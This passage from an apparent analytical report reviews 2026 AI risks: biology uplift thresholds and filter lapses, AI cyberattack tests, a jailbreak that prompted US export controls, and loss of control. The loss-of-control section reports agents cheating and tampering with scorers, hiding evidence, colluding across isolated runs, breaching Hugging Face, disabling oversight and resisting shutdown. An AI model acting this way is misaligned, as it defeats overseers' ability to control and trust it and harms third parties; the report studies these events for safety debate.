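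By 2026 the precaution had become routine. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, records the same decision. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, as having reached that level. The classification began with the company's most capable model in 2025 and now covers models well below the frontier.

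The dispute is therefore now about the higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic had changed the threshold. The earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors develop novel weapons, whereas the new one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new wording among the changes to its policy since February. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of revisions to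 the company's terms.

If Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, it probably met the old threshold. One advantage of the new wording is that testers can compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. But the new threshold is also higher, and the company that raised it has to clear its own models for release.

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind with Mythos 5.1. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked the teams to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, a harmless task that calls for similar expertise. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

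That result suggests that a model can already stand in for some specialists. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In red-teaming, the model overrated its plans until users challenged it, and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was only modestly different and shared several of the same faults.

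In November the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another pair of exercises, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the model's predecessor, Opus 5.5. But no submitted plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

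Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but he objected that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its mind. He also doubted that its methods would catch a sudden jump in advance. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, posted on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR asked for new tests of the higher threshold and for independent assessment. Unless Anthropic states what score would cross the threshold, it can keep judging each small improvement too small to matter.

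### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic no longer waits for a model to cross the higher threshold before adding safeguards, which gives it some protection against its own errors of judgement. It restricted the Mythos models' help with dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons, even though it had judged the models to be below that threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos.

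The danger to the public then depends more on whether the safeguards work than on what the model can do, and their record is mixed. The Next Web, citing the August risk report, wrote that Anthropic's biological filters had not run on its platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. In that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

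Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and conceded that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

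Tight filters can block students, doctors and vaccine researchers along with attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change gave up little protection if most of the blocked requests were innocent, but outsiders can't check whether they were without seeing them.

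The known cases of suspected misuse involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the users were scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development". This is far from proving that anyone intended to make a weapon, since much legitimate research could support one. The physician Céline Gounder counted five cases and, in *Anthropic report* (2026), stressed that the company had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed against such use.

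These cases are a reason not to rely too much on trials with novices. A scientist can spot a model's mistakes, already has the practical skills and may work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that these advantages explain why models seem to help trained researchers more than they helped the beginners in Cambridge.

### How much the models help

Sceptics can make a good case from the trials. Dangerous information was available long before chatbots, and materials and manual skill are harder to obtain. In the only large laboratory trial, novices with the best models of the day were no more likely to finish than those without. Specialists had wrongly predicted a large effect, a reason to distrust their other predictions. A company that treats a model as having reached a threshold is also admitting that it does not know whether the model has reached it. Restrictions based on that uncertainty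 slow down people trying to cure diseases.

The sceptics are right that the models of mid-2025 had no large effect on beginners. Their case is weaker for later models, which make fewer errors in written work and save experts more time. The trial also showed that a lack of manual skill does not stop every novice, since nine of the 153 finished the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI.

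A small effect can also matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose amateurs had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that killed 10 million people, and models made this 1.4 times as likely. The added risk would be four in 100,000 a year, or an average of 400 deaths a year. The starting chance is invented, and the factor of 1.4 comes from single laboratory tasks, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. A government could reasonably consider an added risk of this size intolerable, even though no trial of ordinary size would detect it.

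Much of the disagreement is over whether better advice will eventually make up for missing practical skill. A new laboratory trial could test this, but a rough calculation suggests that it would need about 600 participants, four times as many as in Cambridge, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would also take time. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by June 2026 Anthropic was already unsure whether its newest model had reached the higher threshold.

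## Spring 2026: cyberattacks on critical systems

Evidence about cyberattacks accumulated faster than evidence about biology, partly because researchers can test whether a model can break into a company's network by using a copy of the network, while testing whether it helps people make a virus takes a laboratory, volunteers and months of work. Cybersecurity was a single word in the Bletchley Declaration's list of worrying domains, and the ministers in Seoul left it off their list of dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models after officials learned of a way around the safeguards on one model's hacking abilities.

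### When an attack becomes a catastrophe

Most large programs contain flaws that their makers don't know about. Finding one that an intruder could use has usually taken a skilled person days or weeks, and such people are scarce, so many systems are safe mainly because nobody has looked at them closely. A model that finds flaws easily removes that protection because it can search thousands of programs, including obscure ones that control pumps or railway signals and that few experts would have studied.

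Cyberattacks were expensive long before 2026. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion, but most of it was lost business and ruined computers, and the companies recovered.

A catastrophic attack would have to stop something people need for longer than they can cope without it. In the water company example, the town gets through three weeks because tankers, bottled water and engineers arrive from elsewhere. If a flaw in shared control software cut off water to 50 towns on the same day, those towns would compete for the same tankers.

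Failures can also spread between services. Water pumps and telephone masts need electricity, and repair crews need telephones. Once backup batteries and fuel run out, each failure slows the repair of the others. Physical damage would prolong the outages, since a company can reinstall software in days but may wait many months for a large transformer.

The harm therefore depends heavily on how many systems fail together and how long they stay down. Tests of AI models measure how well a model breaks into systems, but they don't measure either of these factors.

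### What British testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the most detailed public tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The testers began with puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

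Real attacks combine many skills that the puzzles test separately, so the institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of control system that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computing, so its failure is weak evidence about how it would have handled the control system.

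Both results were soon out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that the AI Security Institute tested a few weeks later, passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both simulations.

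| Model | The Last Ones (corporate network) | Cooling Tower (industrial control) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The change over time is much clearer, because two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner tasks.

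The institute also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

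These tests may understate what the models can do, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the testers' computation limit. An attacker with more money could let it run for longer.

In other ways the tests were easy. The networks were small, the testers gave the model its initial access, nobody was defending the systems, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Conditions at the invented water company were fairly similar, since its alerts went to an inbox that nobody read at the weekend. A bank with security staff on duty all night is a harder target, and the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against one. It planned to add active defenders to later tests.

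Anthropic made a broader claim about the next model, Mythos 5, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this because it sells the model for defending networks, but the British results for Mythos 5's predecessor make the claim plausible.

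### What attackers have done

Actual attacks are less well documented than tests, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000.

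Three months later, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group directed Claude Code at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers had told the model it was working for a security firm, much as the extortionist does in the water company example. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

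These cases show that criminals and spies use models for real intrusions, and that a model can carry out most of an intrusion. The harm was theft and extortion. By Anthropic's account, neither campaign cut off an essential service. Both predate Mythos. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was different because no person ordered it.

In the spring of 2026, the case for treating cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk rested mostly on simulations. It was still stronger than the case for biological weapons, because the models carried out the whole simulated attack themselves. In the biology trials, novices had to turn a model's advice into laboratory work, and most of them couldn't.

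### Why defenders need the same ability

Engineers have to find software flaws before they can repair them, so a model that cannot find flaws for an attacker cannot find them for engineers either. Biology has a similar overlap between medicine and weapons, but a software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, and no vaccine maker can reach that many people as quickly.

Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was mainly meant to let them fix software before attackers had anything comparable. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

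Those numbers are encouraging only if somebody makes the repairs. One team fixing ten flaws a day would need 620 days for the serious ones alone. Many teams can share the work, but each repair also has to reach the people who use the software. A phone installs an update overnight, but a water company may have to shut down a treatment plant to do it, or may depend on a supplier that closed years ago. Publishing a repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

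Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and they can start before attackers do if a developer gives them early access to a model. Well-staffed companies will probably use that time well, but small utilities may not, and an attacker who wants to cause harm can target the weakest ones.

President Trump's administration recognised this problem in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. The order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs.

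### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model.

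Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

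That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had only verbally described a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company complied with the directive but argued that if governments recalled models over such a narrow weakness, no developer could release a new model.

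Amazon researchers raised the concern after they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

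This is good evidence that the researchers had not obtained anything new from Fable 5, but it doesn't completely resolve the worry. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a small gap in those safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one, whereas no jailbreak of Haiku could release an ability that Haiku lacks. However, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a jailbreak that unlocked its hacking abilities in general.

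The government had been among those testers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration said Amazon had given a warning that Anthropic failed to take seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military use of its models. That dispute makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the jailbreak motivated the June order.

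More than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked for the restrictions to end. Defenders had also lost access to the models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that these defenders included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

### Trusted partners

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Their delegates talked, mainly with Lutnick, about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) quoted a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. Access appealed to allies because they could use the models to strengthen their defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7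 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. No European bank had yet received access to Mythos, although security experts thought the model could greatly increase attacks on banks.

Foreign governments, which until then had mostly worried about the harm an American model might do to them, now also worried about losing access to it. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) quotes Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, as saying that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Arthur Mensch had made the same argument in New Delhi four months earlier, when the danger that a supplier might switch off its service was still hypothetical.

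The first exemption was narrower than the idea discussed in Evian. On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the organisations as American ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Allied governments were still waiting for access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, so even approved organisations could not count on keeping their access.

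On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

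Companies continued to limit some models to trusted partners after the ban. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It said it did not want this to become the long-term default. Anthropic kept separate access rules for its models in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

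Such a head start is valuable only while attackers lack an equivalent model. Nextgov noted that Chinese open models were already beginning to show similar cyber capabilities. The choice of partners matters more if the head start is short, because a company left off the list may get the model at about the same time as its attackers.

### Whether Washington had set a threshold

Lutnick's order imposed a restriction, but it lacked the other parts of a capability threshold, since it stated no ability and set no test.

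The stated criterion was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. This criterion concerns who might use the models rather than what they can do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the cited rule applies to a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

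If officials' real criterion was hacking ability, they applied it unevenly. GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as Mythos Preview in the British tests, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in April that anyone could already use it. Its safeguards may have differed from Fable 5's, but the Commerce Department published no comparison.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked what evidence the department had required, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade it to restore access (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

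The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Export law lets a government act within hours, which is useful in an emergency, but it was poorly suited to a fault that Anthropic could fix with a better filter.

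Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion measures uplift, and Amazon's technique would score low on it. The scale needs outside checking because it would restrain the companies writing it, but even a rough version would have given the Commerce Department a way to measure severity in June.

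The executive order that President Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter comes much closer to a government threshold. It directs officials to build a benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

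The White House said in August that it had completed the framework on time, but the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, The Next Web reported. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. Hiding the threshold is harder to defend. The experts in the 2024 survey wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds, and without that nobody outside the government can tell whether the government treats rival companies alike.

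The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, according to people familiar with it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A voluntary review would do little about foreign developers in any case, but a delay would matter most for open-weight models because no order like Lutnick's could recall them after release.

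## Summer 2026: loss of human control

Criminals and spies chose the targets of the cyberattacks that Anthropic documented in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. British officials had called loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed" before the Bletchley summit. After July it was harder to call the risk hypothetical, but the dispute continued, partly because official documents define loss of control differently.

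### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in August 2025, applies the term when people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's first thematic brief.

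Bengio and colleagues define loss of control most narrowly. Suppose the model in charge of the town's pumps switches off the pressure checks and an engineer disconnects it an hour later. By their definition, the company never lost control, because it regained control easily. Under the other two definitions, the answer depends on how one reads "or". If control is lost only when people can do none of the three things listed, the company kept control, because the engineer stopped the model. If failing at one of them is enough, almost any software fault counts as a loss of control, and the company lost control as soon as the model ignored its instructions.

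The word "reliably" also matters. If the engineer noticed the problem only because they happened to walk past the right screen, the company could stop the model, but not reliably.

None of the three definitions mentions casualties. A system could escape human control without harming anyone, so linking loss of control to catastrophe requires a separate argument. Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call "passive" loss of control, the slow process British officials described in 2023, in which people hand over decisions until they can't take them back. They treat it mainly as a risk to human autonomy.

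### Four steps to a system nobody can stop

The usual argument runs as follows. A model pursues something its developers did not intend, it has the ability to act on that, it has the opportunity, and people cannot readily stop it. ("Pursues" is shorthand here. It means that the model's behaviour keeps tending towards some result, whether or not there is anything it is like to be the model.)

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Developers train a model by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the model may learn to pursue the stand-in instead. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always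 in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

Neither of those systems was dangerous, but early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that training rewards by mistake. Punishing such behaviour has led some models to learn to evade the monitoring instead of doing the task properly. A person could also deliberately set a system against human control, perhaps out of malice or because they are attached to an AI companion and want to free it from its restrictions. Nobody knows how common such motives are.

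Most evidence for the second step, ability, comes from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. This is evidence that models can do such things, but because of the instruction it is only weak evidence that they would do them unprompted. In another study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights. Outside such staged settings, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

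In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control, because they failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also noted that the length of the tasks agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. By July, groups of agents were working together on projects for several days.

Opportunity depends on where people deploy a system. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud computing can rent servers, which a customer service chatbot cannot do. Developers and customers can block this step more easily than any other, by withholding access, but they also face the most commercial pressure not to, because an agent with few permissions does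 little useful work.

In the last step, the system withstands people's attempts to stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concludes that agents used internally at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without the company's authority. It also concludes that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. In early 2026, the first three steps were therefore plausible on a small scale, but the agents were missing the fourth.

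In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the UN panel was more pessimistic about the fourth step. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, and wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The lack of a guarantee proves less than it seems to, since most complicated software comes without one, but most software does not resist being switched off, even in a test.

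It is tempting to multiply the chances of the four steps and get a comfortingly small number. Four separate chances of 10% give one in 10,000. However, the same skill at deception that helps a model act on an unintended goal also makes the model harder to catch. If a model that took the first step had an even chance at each of the other three, the result would be one in 80. (These figures are invented. Nobody has reliable ones.)

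### The break-in at Hugging Face

The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers events from May to July 2026. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations, AI agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

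METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents an outside team's findings on the week of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scorer. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

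People were slow to notice. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

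The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But under their agreement with the company, the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about why nobody stopped them sooner.

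### Whether it was loss of control

Booth wrote that observers were calling the incident the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. The UN panel more cautiously called it an unusually clear warning, from outside the laboratory, of one way people might lose control. The definitions support the panel's caution to varying degrees.

| Source | What has to be true | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
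| Bengio and colleagues | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Not met, since people stopped the activity |
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Doubtful, since OpenAI could apparently still modify the models and shut them down |
| UN panel | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | Met if failing to constrain the agents is enough |

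The period before anyone understood what was happening is the awkward part. OpenAI could presumably have ended the test on any day in June, but it did not know it needed to. The water company was in the same position when its alarm sent alerts to an inbox nobody read. Neither company stopped the problem until someone noticed it.

The breach did little damage. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official view, records access to internal data and service credentials and states that Hugging Face contained the breach. There are no reported deaths or injuries, so the incident falls far short of California's threshold for catastrophe. It also wouldn't have triggered California's requirement to report a loss of control, which applies only in cases of death or injury.

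This is somewhat reassuring, because there is no sign that the agents were trying to do harm. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description. When agents hid evidence, they were mostly trying to hide it from the automatic scorer.

The small damage is much weaker evidence of what such agents could do elsewhere. Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid, rather than Hugging Face, could have been much worse. It is also worrying that an aim as minor as a better test score led to the attack. AI safety researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain access and resources, because these help with almost anything. In this case, some agents joined the attack to obtain credentials or shared infrastructure.

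Later disclosures make it harder to treat July as a freak event. On 23 September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents used an old German wiki as a message board. The independent researchers who found it say the agents created pages faster than a moderator could delete them. If that is right, the wiki is a better example of the fourth step than the Hugging Face case, because a person tried to stop the agents and for a time could not. However, a wiki moderator has far less power over the agents than their developer does.

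The UN panel concluded that stopping the July activity gave no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents. This is correct, but it does not mean that anything worse will happen. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur.

### AI that builds AI

Automated AI research means using AI to develop better AI. It becomes recursive self-improvement if each generation of models builds a more capable successor with little human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from people typing code on laptops to agents writing entire files, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might "increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems".

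Using AI systems to build their successors could make each step toward loss of human control easier. A model with an unintended goal might pass it on through the training data or code it writes for its successor. Abilities could also grow faster than anyone can test them. If a safety evaluation takes three months and an important new model arrives every six weeks, evaluators will always be reporting on a model that has already been replaced.

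The effect on opportunity may be the most serious. A useful research agent needs access that a cautious company would otherwise withhold, including training code, many chips and perhaps the weights of the newest model. If people cannot keep up with the volume of work, they will probably hand some of the monitoring to AI as well.

This fear depends on research speeding up a great deal. Even if a model can propose 1,000 experiments in an afternoon, running them still takes chips and time. If chips were scarce or the experiments slow, people would have longer to react. Slower automated research might even reduce the risk if developers put the extra effort into safety.

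No declaration from Bletchley to New Delhi mentions automated AI research. The ministers in Seoul came closest with "autonomous replication and adaptation", but a model can copy itself without building a better one. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 included self-improvement without human approval among their red lines. The EU's code, which is not a declaration, also lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control. Companies have given the subject more attention than governments have, and by the end of 2025 it was one of the three dangers they named most often in their safety frameworks.

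After heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier models, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for more in a reply published on 28 September 2026. The reply, by its director of policy, Mark Brakel, has a title urging pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a more cautious statement. They warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

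Brakel wants a limit now, while the industry signatories want to make one possible later. Their caution is convenient for competing companies, but they have a point about the missing tools. Developers already use models to write code, so a ban on AI that helps to build AI would stop work that nobody considers dangerous. A narrower rule might require a person to understand and approve every change to a model's training. An inspector could check for a signed approval, but would find it much harder to check whether the person who signed it had understood the change.

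### Takeover or bad engineering

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

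The July incident fits the first part of this very well, since hundreds of agents put great effort into cheating a scorer. A system that has learned to get high scores by any method could score higher still if it controlled the scoring and nobody could interfere. But nothing in July showed agents trying to take power permanently, and METR had found a few months earlier that they could not have held out against a determined shutdown. That may not stay true for three years. If the length of task that agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in that time.

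One of METR's investigators also became more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes finding that agents meant to be isolated from one another had formed large teams. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had spawned several others. Writing in a personal capacity, she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

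The opposing view is that OpenAI ran an unsafe test. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that technically the system did not fail. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak or unenforced. They see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) similarly writes that OpenAI's agents "were not properly restricted", and blames commentators for repeating the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

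Tucker and colleagues also distrust the evidence about motives. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is text that is plausible given its training data and the situation, and that investigators shouldn't read it as a record of intentions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly objected to the humanlike language in a popular retelling by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as a series of secret AI civilisations. Seth, whom Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and containment needed massive improvement.

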